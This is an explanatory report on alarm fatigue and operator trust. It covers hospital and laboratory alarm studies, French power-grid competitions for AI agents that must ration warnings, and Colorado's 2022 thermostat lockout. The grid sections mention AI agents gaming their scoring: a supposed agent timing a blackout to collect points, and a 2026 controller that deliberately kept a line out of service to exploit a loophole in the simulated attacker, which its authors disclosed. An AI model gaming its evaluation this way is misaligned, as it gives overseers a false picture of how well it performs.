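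The most detailed counts of alarms come from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, most of them silent text messages. The audible alarms came to 187 per occupied bed per day, or almost eight an hour, which is more than the industrial guidance recommends for an operator's entire plant.

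Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. Even true alarms did not always call for action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would justify treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

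A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One produced 45% of those the nurses examined. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the monitor's seven channels but adequate in the seventh, which the software could have used to avoid missing heartbeats. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too, so removing the worst source would have reduced the problem but not solved it. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just over the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the limit or turned off repeated alerts about a known rhythm disorder, and the monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. A building controller with a temperature limit half a degree too tight could also raise alarms repeatedly.

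Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They cite a death in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a later hospital study, notes that evidence is lacking on how strongly the number of alarms is linked to alarm fatigue, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses in 2024 and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against the link, since the sample was small and all the nurses worked in units with frequent alarms.

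### Matching responses to reliability

Laboratory experiments can directly measure how people respond to false alarms. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms weaken people's responses, which he called the "cry wolf" effect. In the 1990s James Bliss and colleagues described a more specific pattern, probability matching, in which people who learn that about 40% of alarms are true respond to roughly 40% of them.

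Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose 43 of 100 alarms are true and a person who cannot check them responds to 43 at random. The table compares this with responding to all 100 or to none, counting each needless response as a loss of 1 unit.

| Strategy | Faults missed | Needless responses | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
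|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to all | 0 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Respond to 43% | About 25 | About 25 | 49 | 270 |
| Respond to none | 43 | 0 | 43 | 430 |

A person should respond to every alarm if a miss does more than (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV times as much harm as a needless response, and otherwise to none, where PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of alarms that are true. At a PPV of 1%, that threshold is 99. Matching the response rate to the PPV is never the best policy.

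People move towards all-or-nothing behaviour when alarms are very good or very bad. In the experiment in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the PPV rose from 50% to 90%. Below about 40%, more of them began to ignore nearly all the alarms. An AI fault detector with a PPV of 1% is far below that level.

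### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no alarm. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a simulated production task with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Meyer suggested that people trust a warning system in two ways, through compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (continuing other work when it is silent).

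In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target on course while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

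False alarms did more damage than misses. The group that received false alarms was worse at detecting failures than the group with no alarm, while the group whose alarm usually missed failures was not significantly worse than the unaided group. False alarms also worsened performance on the joystick task, even in the seconds before any alarm had sounded. Participants were apparently watching the gauge themselves, although this alarm never missed a failure.

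An unreliable detector can therefore make operators doubt its alarms and also spend time checking equipment that it has correctly classified as normal. However, Dixon and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two faulty alarms in the joystick task, so the evidence that false alarms are worse comes mainly from the detection results. Their participants also knew in advance which kind of error to expect, which a plant operator may not.

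### Adding a "possible fault" level

A likelihood alarm can reduce false alarms without hiding weak evidence by using two or more thresholds to grade its alerts. Strong evidence produces a red alarm, and weaker evidence produces a yellow warning that there may be a fault.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied graded warnings in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood displays could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so the study was closer to a demonstration than a test.

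In a later, larger Berlin study, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals and decided, from the colour of a signal alone, whether to repair containers of the finished product. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. All three alarm systems used the same evidence and flagged the same 68 containers, but divided them differently. The fault counts below follow from the published reliability figures.

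| Alarm system | Signal | Containers flagged | Faulty containers among them | Containers participants repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

The remaining 32 containers got a green signal, and about one of them was faulty. With only red and green, participants ignored 30 of the 68 alarms and had no way to tell which ones to ignore. With a yellow level, they responded to every red alarm and to fewer than a quarter of the warnings. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four.

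The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Missing a fault is usually the more dangerous error, and Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in how many faulty containers participants missed. If participants chose at random within each colour, the table implies that they repaired about 16 faulty containers with two levels, 17 or 18 with three, and 20 with four. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference that small.

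The drawback of the middle level is that people learn to ignore it, even when it is right. The yellow level in the three-level system contained about half of all the faults, and participants would have left most of them unrepaired. This was sensible in the experiment because a missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points, so the 29% chance of a fault at yellow did not justify a repair. In a plant where a missed fault costs ten times as much as an inspection, the same warning would justify an inspection.

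The result changes when operators can check the evidence behind an alarm, because the middle level then mainly saves them time. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, some of the 60 participants could click to see a container's raw data before deciding. Those with a two-level system checked 92% of the alarms. Those with three levels checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. The three-level group did better at the ordering task because they had more time for it, but both groups made about the same number of wrong decisions about the containers.

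Other studies have had mixed results. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to respond to the true ones, especially under a high workload. Colcombe, in a dissertation on warnings about nearby aircraft, found that adding a third warning level did not make up for the harm a low alert threshold did to performance on other tasks.

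The four-level system may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. Participants repaired most of the red and amber containers and almost none of the yellow ones, so they may have treated the four levels as two, with a stricter threshold than the original two-level alarm. A plain red alarm at that threshold would flag 34 containers, 23 of them faulty. The original alarm flagged 29 faulty containers, but participants would have had to respond to at least 79% of its alarms to repair 23 of them, and they responded to 56%. The same laboratory later tested the stricter red alarm with 60 students. The alarm missed more faults than the other systems did, but participants using it missed the fewest because they acted on its alarms.

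For slow faults in buildings, such as a chiller that is gradually losing efficiency, a stricter threshold is probably better, because the evidence will grow and the alarm will only be delayed. For a gas leak, the delay could be worse than the false alarms. A middle warning level is useful if somebody has a defined task when it appears. A "possible fault" could go on a technician's inspection list for the next morning instead of sounding in the control room. A yellow message that requires no action does not count as an alarm under IChemE's definition. Metrorail's minor alarms, for example, required no response and were deleted automatically after a minute.

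### Alarm handling in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic control-room task in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. The first group had ordinary alarms. The second had an alarm system that filtered and prioritised them, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps for recovery.

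Prioritising alarms made little difference in the two failures with few alarms. In the third failure, a loss of cooling that set off a flood of alarms, the group with prioritised alarms was less likely to let the reactor's temperature reach the highest alarm level. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.034), but it was one of 31 comparisons, and a few of those would look significant by chance. The researchers reported that the group without prioritisation adjusted the cooling more accurately.

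The AI system had the opposite pattern. In the two simpler failures, participants who used it reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms to deal with. In the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. A system that helps mainly with simpler failures could be risky if operators come to depend on it, and Amazu and colleagues warn against relying on the AI system too much.

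Alarm design is also a concern in other kinds of control room. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, warns that badly designed alarm systems "can also create more problems than they purport to solve". It mentions alarm floods, false alarms, unclear messages and signals that do not stand out.

### Displays at the edge of attention

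Graded alarms still interrupt people. In the mid-1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown at the research centre Xerox PARC proposed "calm technology", which stays at the edge of a person's attention and moves to the centre only when needed. One of their examples was the artist Natalie Jeremijenko's Dangling String, a plastic cord that hung from an office ceiling. A small motor twitched the cord as data passed through the computer network, so it barely moved on a quiet day and whirled noisily on a busy one.

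A control room could show an AI optimiser's doubt in a similar way. A strip of light along the wall might widen as fewer candidate actions pass the safety screen, so that operators could see the trend before a handover without having to acknowledge it. Drawing on earlier work by Woods, Sarter says people must be able to pick up such a signal while doing something else, tell from it how important the interruption is, and judge it without giving it their full attention. Sarter cites Sorkin and colleagues' likelihood displays as an example of a design with this aim.

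There is little evidence that these displays can replace alarms. Weiser and Brown argued from examples and did not compare the cord with an alarm. The likelihood experiments give indirect support, and Colcombe found that sounds quickly drew attention to the warning but at the expense of the other task, which is a reason to look for something quieter. But a display that is easy to ignore may go unnoticed when it matters, particularly if it changes slowly over a shift, and it leaves no record that anyone saw it. It therefore suits doubt that does not yet need a response, and an alarm should replace it when there is a deadline. Engineers could test such a display by measuring how long operators take to notice a change and whether their other work suffers.

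### From students and nurses to plant operators

The experiments made faults common so that they could collect enough data in an hour or two. Participants in Berlin saw about 30 faults in 20 minutes, and even their worst alarm system was right 43% of the time. An operator may wait months for a serious fault and see hundreds of false alarms first. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, report that well over half of the alerts about possible collisions may be false in some air traffic control systems. When real faults are rare, trust can therefore probably fall further than it did in the experiments.

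The stakes have the opposite effect, because a missed container cost a student four euro cents, while a missed leak can cost an operator's company millions. Operators also know the plant, and can often compare instruments or phone a technician. But checking takes much longer than the single click it took in Berlin, and at Marshall it was the experienced staff who had a ready explanation for the alarms. After a practice session, the researchers also told the Berlin students how reliable each colour was. Few plants could give their operators those figures unless they recorded the cause of every alarm.

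Nurses are closer to operators in some ways, since they are professionals doing their real jobs on long shifts. But nurses can look at the patient, while an operator may be many miles from the equipment. The finding that carries over best is that a few badly set limits or poor signals produced a large share of the alarms in San Francisco, at the petrochemical plant and on the Metrorail.

The direction of the effect will probably carry over too, because operators at the Australian gas plant ignored alarms much as the students did, but the exact response rates probably will not. A site that adds a "possible fault" level should record how often each level is right and how often staff act on it, and then change the thresholds if staff ignore too many true warnings. Even a good alarm will not get a response every time. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from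 the UK safety regulator, credits the combination of a basic safety alarm and the operator's response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A designer who relies on such an alarm should expect at least one dangerous event in ten to get past it.

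## A power grid competition that made agents ration their warnings

Guidance on alarm rates gives engineers a target but doesn't stop a controller from raising more alarms than an operator can handle. In 2021 the French grid operator RTE ran a competition that set a hard limit on warnings. Entrants submitted agents, programs that read the state of a simulated power grid every five minutes and chose what to change. An agent could also warn a simulated operator that it might be about to fail, but each warning used up part of an attention budget. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

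The organisers had already run competitions in which agents operated a grid without warning anyone. In their 2021 retrospective, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, they write that they envisioned AI assistants for operators rather than a fully autonomous system, which made trust the next subject to work on.

### The grid, the opponent and the budget

The simulated grid had 36 substations, about a third of a standard test network. Each scenario lasted a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. The agent had to keep power lines from overloading. It could switch lines or rearrange the connections inside a substation at little cost, or change the power stations' output at a high cost. If a line stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically and its power moved to other lines, which could then overload. The scenario ended in a blackout as soon as any substation could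 no longer meet its demand.

An adversary, which the organisers called the opponent, made this harder. About once a day, at random times, it disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, and it tended to choose heavily loaded ones. Agents could simulate an action's effect before taking it, but they could not find out when the next attack would come.

Each alarm used 1 unit of the agent's attention budget, which regained 1.5 units a day while the agent stayed silent, up to a maximum of 3. An agent that starts with a full budget and raises alarms at 9:00, 9:15 and 9:30 a.m. empties it and cannot raise another until about 1:30 the next morning, because regaining one unit takes 16 hours. In the long run the budget allows 1.5 alarms a day, roughly a hundredth of the six an hour in industrial guidance. The two limits are not directly comparable, since each alarm in the competition was supposed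 to start a detailed study by the operator.

### What counted as a useful warning

An alarm was valid if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues chose this window to give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. They considered a warning sent in the last ten minutes too late, and one sent more than an hour ahead not selective enough. The alarm also had to name which of three areas of the grid was in trouble.

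An agent that completed the week received an alarm score of 100. If a blackout followed a valid alarm, the score was between 0 and 100, depending on the timing and the area. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

A needless alarm lost no points directly, but it used up budget that the agent might need later. A perfectly announced blackout earned the same alarm score as no blackout, so an agent that was likely to fail anyway might have gained points by choosing a convenient moment to fail. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the scenarios where the two best agents failed and found no sign of it.

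### What the two best agents did

The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of its eight. The table groups all 16 failures by how long before the blackout the agent sent its best-timed alarm.

| Minutes before the blackout | Winner's failures | Runner-up's failures | Alarm score |
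|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 1 | −200 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 35 | 2 | 0 | 66.7 and 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | −200 |

Nine valid warnings out of 16 is much better than chance. An agent that raised an alarm every 16 hours would hit a 50-minute window about 5% of the time.

In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the agent did raise an alarm, but exactly ten minutes before the blackout, at the edge of the window, where a warning gets no credit. The same alarm one step earlier would have scored at least 24 instead of −200. These blackouts often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. A line can stay overloaded for only about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits for an overload before raising an alarm has little chance of warning in time.

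The winner was better at waiting for the right moment. It searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and it reacted quickly to any overload. Its budget was too low to send an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

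In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and ran out of budget. It then made a long series of changes to the grid, which Marot and colleagues read as a sign that it had no plan. It failed without a valid warning. The winner survived the same evening with four actions. It later failed about an hour and a half before the end of the week, but had saved enough budget to warn 20 minutes ahead.

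Some of the good timing was probably luck. In two other scenarios, which produced four of the nine valid warnings, both agents sent a well-timed alarm and then ran out of budget. Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents would have sent at least one more if they could.

The winner ran the grid for about 132 simulated days and raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 in total. Only five of these, about one in 17, were valid warnings of a blackout. The runner-up raised about 106 alarms, with one valid warning for every 26. The other alarms were not necessarily mistakes, because the agent may have been in real danger and then recovered, but a human operator would have started a study each time. At one valid warning in 17, the studies would still be worthwhile, because an unannounced blackout surely does more than 16 times as much harm as an unnecessary study.

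### The formula behind the scores

The published scores do not fit the published formula. If d is the distance in minutes from the ideal time of 35 minutes, the printed formula is

score = 100 × (1 − d/25) × area factor

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 otherwise. In one scenario the winner's alarm came 45 minutes before the blackout, so d is 10. The formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60 for the right area and about 40 for the wrong one. The published score is 56.

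A squared time penalty fits:

score = 100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × area factor

Here the time part is 100 × (1 − 0.16) = 84, and two-thirds of 84 is 56. The same formula reproduces the other eight scores. The simulator's training reward, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, also uses a squared time penalty, but its factor for a wrong area is 0.5. The journal version, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), repeats both the linear formula and the scores that do not fit it.

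Under the squared formula, an alarm that is ten minutes off loses 16% of its points instead of 40%, so the agents' timing was a little worse than their scores suggest. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid warnings earned full marks for naming the right area. The winner sent another alarm at exactly the ideal time, but that alarm still lost a third of its points.

Some of the other eight alarms may have named several areas, including the right one. RTE's training code gives such an alarm no credit for location, and the competition may have applied the same rule. Picking one of three areas at random would be right about three times in nine, so it is plausible that some of these alarms named more than one. Either way, the operator would have had half an hour to prevent a blackout without knowing which part of the grid to study.

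The scores in the table of failures also differ from those on the official leaderboard. Averaged over all 24 scenarios, they come to about 55 for the winner and 41 for the runner-up, while the leaderboard gives 51.94 and 31.17. The order is the same, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

### Why a better controller can be harder to predict

Marot and colleagues then tested whether simple alarm rules would do as well. They attached the same rules to two agents, a passive one that never changed anything and a capable one that simulated many possible corrections. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios in this test, so each had 24 blackouts to warn of.

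The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 of the 24 scenarios with the passive agent and in 10 with the capable one. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if a loss would cause a large overload. This increased the successful warnings to 21 for the passive agent but only 13 for the capable one. With so few scenarios, chance could easily explain the gap between 14 and 10, but less easily the gap between 21 and 13.

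Failures under the passive agent are easy to predict because it cannot rescue the grid. If a line is out and another is overloaded, a blackout usually follows. The capable agent fixes many of these problems, so the rule wastes budget on alarms about blackouts that never happen. The failures the agent cannot fix tend to be more complex or more sudden.

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose the grid faces 100 dangerous events, 80 slow and 20 sudden. An alarm rule gives a timely warning for 90% of the slow events and 20% of the sudden ones. The passive agent fails every time, while the capable agent fixes 70 of the slow events.

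| | Passive agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts | 100 | 30 |
| Blackouts with a timely warning | 76 (76%) | 13 (43%) |
| Blackouts without one | 24 | 17 |
| Alarms with no blackout afterwards | 0 | 63 |

The capable agent is clearly better, with fewer blackouts of both kinds. But a smaller share of its blackouts comes with a warning, and only 13 of its 76 alarms are followed by a blackout. An operator who judged the system by its alarms would think it had become less reliable. With an attention budget, the 63 needless alarms could also use up the units needed for the other 13.

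One remedy is to base the alarm on the controller's plan, as the winner did, so that an overload the agent expects to fix doesn't trigger it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these competitions, describes a similar approach by the third-place agent, which searched ahead through possible actions and used the search to identify critical situations early. Marot and colleagues thought a learned alarm model might do better. Whichever method they choose, engineers should retest the alarm after every improvement to the controller, because the improvement changes which failures remain.

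### What the budget leaves out

No real operators took part in the competition, so nobody took over the grid when an agent raised an alarm, and the alarm itself did not change the simulation. The competition could therefore test whether agents predicted their failures, but not whether 35 minutes' notice would have prevented any of them.

The budget is a guess about human attention. It limits the number of interruptions but does not model alarm fatigue. Every alarm in the competition reduced the budget by 1, whether it came at 4 am on a quiet night or in the middle of a storm. Marot and colleagues write that trust should grow after a relevant warning and shrink after an irrelevant one, but the budget recovered at the same speed whether or not the last three alarms were useful.

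A hard limit would also be dangerous in a real control room. A storm can cause four separate emergencies in a day, and a controller should always be able to report the fourth. The budget makes more sense during training and testing, where it rewards agents for being selective. In a working system, an urgent alarm should always go through, and engineers can investigate what went wrong in any week that goes over budget.

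The scores come from 2021 agents on a small synthetic grid, so they are weak evidence of what a current system could do. The relation between how good a controller is and how predictable its failures are does not depend on those scores, and is likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Alerts in the 2023 competition

In 2023 RTE and the Île-de-France Region ran a competition on the full test network, with 118 substations and 186 lines. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a consultancy that entered, explains that agents now had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour.

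This is a fairer task, because an agent has to identify the lines whose loss would endanger the grid instead of guessing when a random attack will come. Grid operators already think in these terms under the N-1 standard, which requires a grid to remain secure after any single component fails.

The simulator's default rewards, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, also give needless alerts a direct cost:

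| After an attack on a line | Alert already raised | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| A blackout occurs within the hour | +2 | −10 |

Suppose the agent estimates that an attack on a line would cause a blackout with probability p. Raising the alert has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Staying silent has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Raising the alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent can follow this policy only if its estimates are calibrated, so the rule rewards accurate doubt in a way the 2021 budget did not.

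An alert does not affect the reward if no attack comes, so an agent can keep one on a weak line all day without penalty. Alerts this persistent would be intolerable as alarms but quite useful as a list on a screen. An example agent by RTE (2023) produces such a list by simulating the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and raising alerts for the worst cases.

Artelys gives these scores for the top three entries:

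| Entry | Total | Operation | Use of renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The totals are consistent with weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for alerts. Without the alerts, and with the other two weights kept in proportion, the second entry would have beaten Artelys by 69.2 to 66.2, so warnings decided the result in this table. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* ranks Artelys second, behind a team whose agent is called LJN, and Artelys has a commercial interest in its own version of the results.

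Artelys thinks better interfaces between operators and agents are probably the most crucial step before anyone can use such agents in a control room. It adds that the results still need testing on real networks, and has worked with RTE on part of this. According to AIODP's *AIRGo* (2023), the two planned to connect the competition's software to an industrial simulator that European grid operators already use, so that agents could run on real grid data.

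### AI4REALNET and tools that advise operators

The European Union and Switzerland now fund a larger project, AI4REALNET (AI for real-world network operation). One of its papers, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), describes assistants that recommend actions to operators in real time, so full automation isn't needed. The project planned three open competitions for 2026, on power grids, railways and air traffic, according to AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*.

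The power grid competition dropped warnings from its score, so entrants had no reason to spend time on them. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as 80% operation and 20% use of low-carbon energy. The ratio between those two parts was the same in 2023, when warnings also counted.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, which uses simulation and conventional optimisation rather than a learned decision rule, completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. Part of its success comes from a loophole. The opponent cancelled an attack on a region if any line it could attack there was already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 local test runs, the opponent attacked 62 times with this trick in use and 2,378 times without it. The researchers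 disclose this and warn that an attacker who could choose another line might exploit the missing one. Most of the controller's performance does not depend on the trick, since it completed 706 of the 764 runs with it and 679 without it.

The controller already calculates something close to a warning. When a line is overloaded and a simulation shows that the controller's chosen action would not keep the grid running for the next 40 minutes, it looks for an action that would keep the grid running longer. If it found none, it could warn an operator, with about as much notice as Marot and colleagues considered ideal. But the simulation leaves out unexpected line failures, so it would miss the sudden blackouts that the 2021 agents failed to anticipate.

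Learning to predict failure further ahead has proved difficult. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict which actions would keep the grid running after a line failure, between about 3 and 17 hours ahead. The models they used to rank actions scored between 0.57 and 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. This is only indirect evidence that learned alarms will be hard to build, because the task was to choose actions rather than to warn people, and it covered a much longer period than half an hour.

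Tools meant for control rooms mostly avoid having to decide when to interrupt by leaving every decision to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one such tool, GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded grid. An operator choosing between plans needs to see how uncertain each one is, and the paper lists measures of uncertainty and reliability among the things still needed. It also recommends introducing such tools gradually, so that operators can learn how far to trust them.

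Assistants built on language models are taking the same advisory role. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews several, including GAIA, which leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, and DrAgent, which shows its reasoning about a fault step by step. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first version of a system in which AI agents turn an engineer's request into grid simulations and summarise the results. The system's requirements include human oversight and a traceable record of the agents' actions.

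Operators usually can't converse with infrastructure AI, but they can ask these assistants why a plan might fail. The operator has to think of asking, though, so an assistant that waits for questions would have been little help in the six failures of 2021 where the alarm came ten minutes before the blackout.

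## Thermostats and blinds: how occupants correct a building

A grid operator can study the network before acting on a warning, but the people inside a building usually have only a thermostat, a blind switch or an app, and someone else decides whether those controls work.

### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports temperatures in the 90s °F that day. Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's home and got a message that the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". The thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). The utility, not an AI system, decided to lock the thermostats, which it controlled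 remotely.

The customers had all joined AC Rewards, a demand response programme that paid them to change their electricity use when the grid needed it. They received $100 for joining and $25 a year, and in return Xcel could raise their temperature settings on hot afternoons. KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) puts enrolment at roughly 45,600, so the lock affected about half of those enrolled.

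Customers could normally cancel a change, but not during an energy emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022). It quotes an Xcel spokeswoman as saying that customers "are aware of this when they enroll", but Talarico said he had no idea. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that a power plant outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He pointed out that the programme was voluntary and that this was the first lockout in its six years.

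Xcel may have disclosed the exception without most customers taking it in. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse. Xcel called 15 events that summer, each lasting four or six hours, and raised thermostats by 4 °F. In a small survey of new members, over half expected a change of only 2 or 3 °F, and just 10% knew the hours given on the website. Customers who misunderstood the routine terms were unlikely to remember an exception Xcel had never used.

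Guidehouse also advised Xcel to promote customers' control of their devices, and to consider a temperature threshold for events if it did not have one. Xcel published its response in April 2022, four months before the lockout. On the enrolment page it runs with a partner, Xcel now tells customers that they can "opt out of any event, any time", and does not mention emergencies.

### One override and thousands

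One household's override makes no difference to a power grid, but thousands at once can cancel the measure's entire effect, because an air conditioner uses more power than usual while it cools a warm house back down.

Suppose each air conditioner draws 3 kW when running and normally runs two-thirds of the time on a hot afternoon, so it averages 2 kW. Raising the thermostat cuts this to 1 kW. If the household overrides the change, the machine runs continuously for a while at 3 kW. With 22,000 homes, the totals are:

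| Share of homes that override | Reduction from the other homes | Extra demand from overrides | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home | 22 MW | 0.001 MW | 22 MW |
| 20% | 17.6 MW | 4.4 MW | 13.2 MW |
| 35% | 14.3 MW | 7.7 MW | 6.6 MW |
| 50% | 11 MW | 11 MW | 0 |

Xcel's case for a lock is therefore stronger than any single complaint suggests. If demand exceeds supply, a utility may have to use rolling blackouts. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature, describes these as planned, usually short outages that rotate between regions to prevent larger failures. A house locked at 79 °F still has some cooling, which it would lose in a blackout. But in these reports Xcel did not say how close it was to blackouts, and a household with a sick or elderly member can't judge from a thermostat message whether the emergency justifies the heat.

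Locking thermostats is defensible as the last step before a blackout, if the lock releases at a maximum indoor temperature and people at medical risk are exempt. The maximum would also have helped sort out the complaints. A house at 88 °F either had a thermostat set much higher than Talarico's or an air conditioner that could not keep up, and unlocking the thermostat would help only if the setting was the problem.

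Utilities also have alternatives to locking thermostats. Sacramento's municipal utility always allows overrides. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the utility tried starting events at different times for different groups of homes so that the reduction in demand would last. In four-hour events in 2024, homes that started together saved 1.32 kW each in the best hour but only 0.34 kW in the worst. Staggered homes saved between 0.48 and 0.66 kW. Staggering improved the worst hour by about 40%, but the average reduction fell from 0.70 to 0.54 kW.

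The same utility charged some customers an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, so overriding was expensive but still possible. These customers saved 34% more than the others, though the utility had mostly picked people whose usage suited the tariff. On a hot day in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) simply encouraged customers to set thermostats to 78 °F or higher, almost the same setting as the 2022 lock.

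### How often people opt out

Opt-out rates vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. Guidehouse's surveys after events in 2020 gave a rate of 20% for Xcel's programme, or 44% among respondents who knew an event had happened. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, cite a 14.8% opt-out rate for California in 2019 from Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), whose *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* used data from 6,389 thermostats in North America. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users of ecobee thermostats overrode 35% of events. A more recent Business Wire report on ecobee's own service gives an average participation rate of 73% across 11 events. The other 27% did not necessarily opt out, since some thermostats may have been offline.

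Some of these opt-out rates probably understate discomfort because, as Bourg and colleagues point out, utilities routinely remove participants who opt out often. The One-Stop Efficiency Shop's *One-Stop Smart Thermostat FAQs* (2020) tells Minnesota businesses that they can cancel as many voluntary events as they need, but that Xcel may remove customers with high opt-out rates. A rate can therefore fall because participants are more comfortable or because uncomfortable ones have left.

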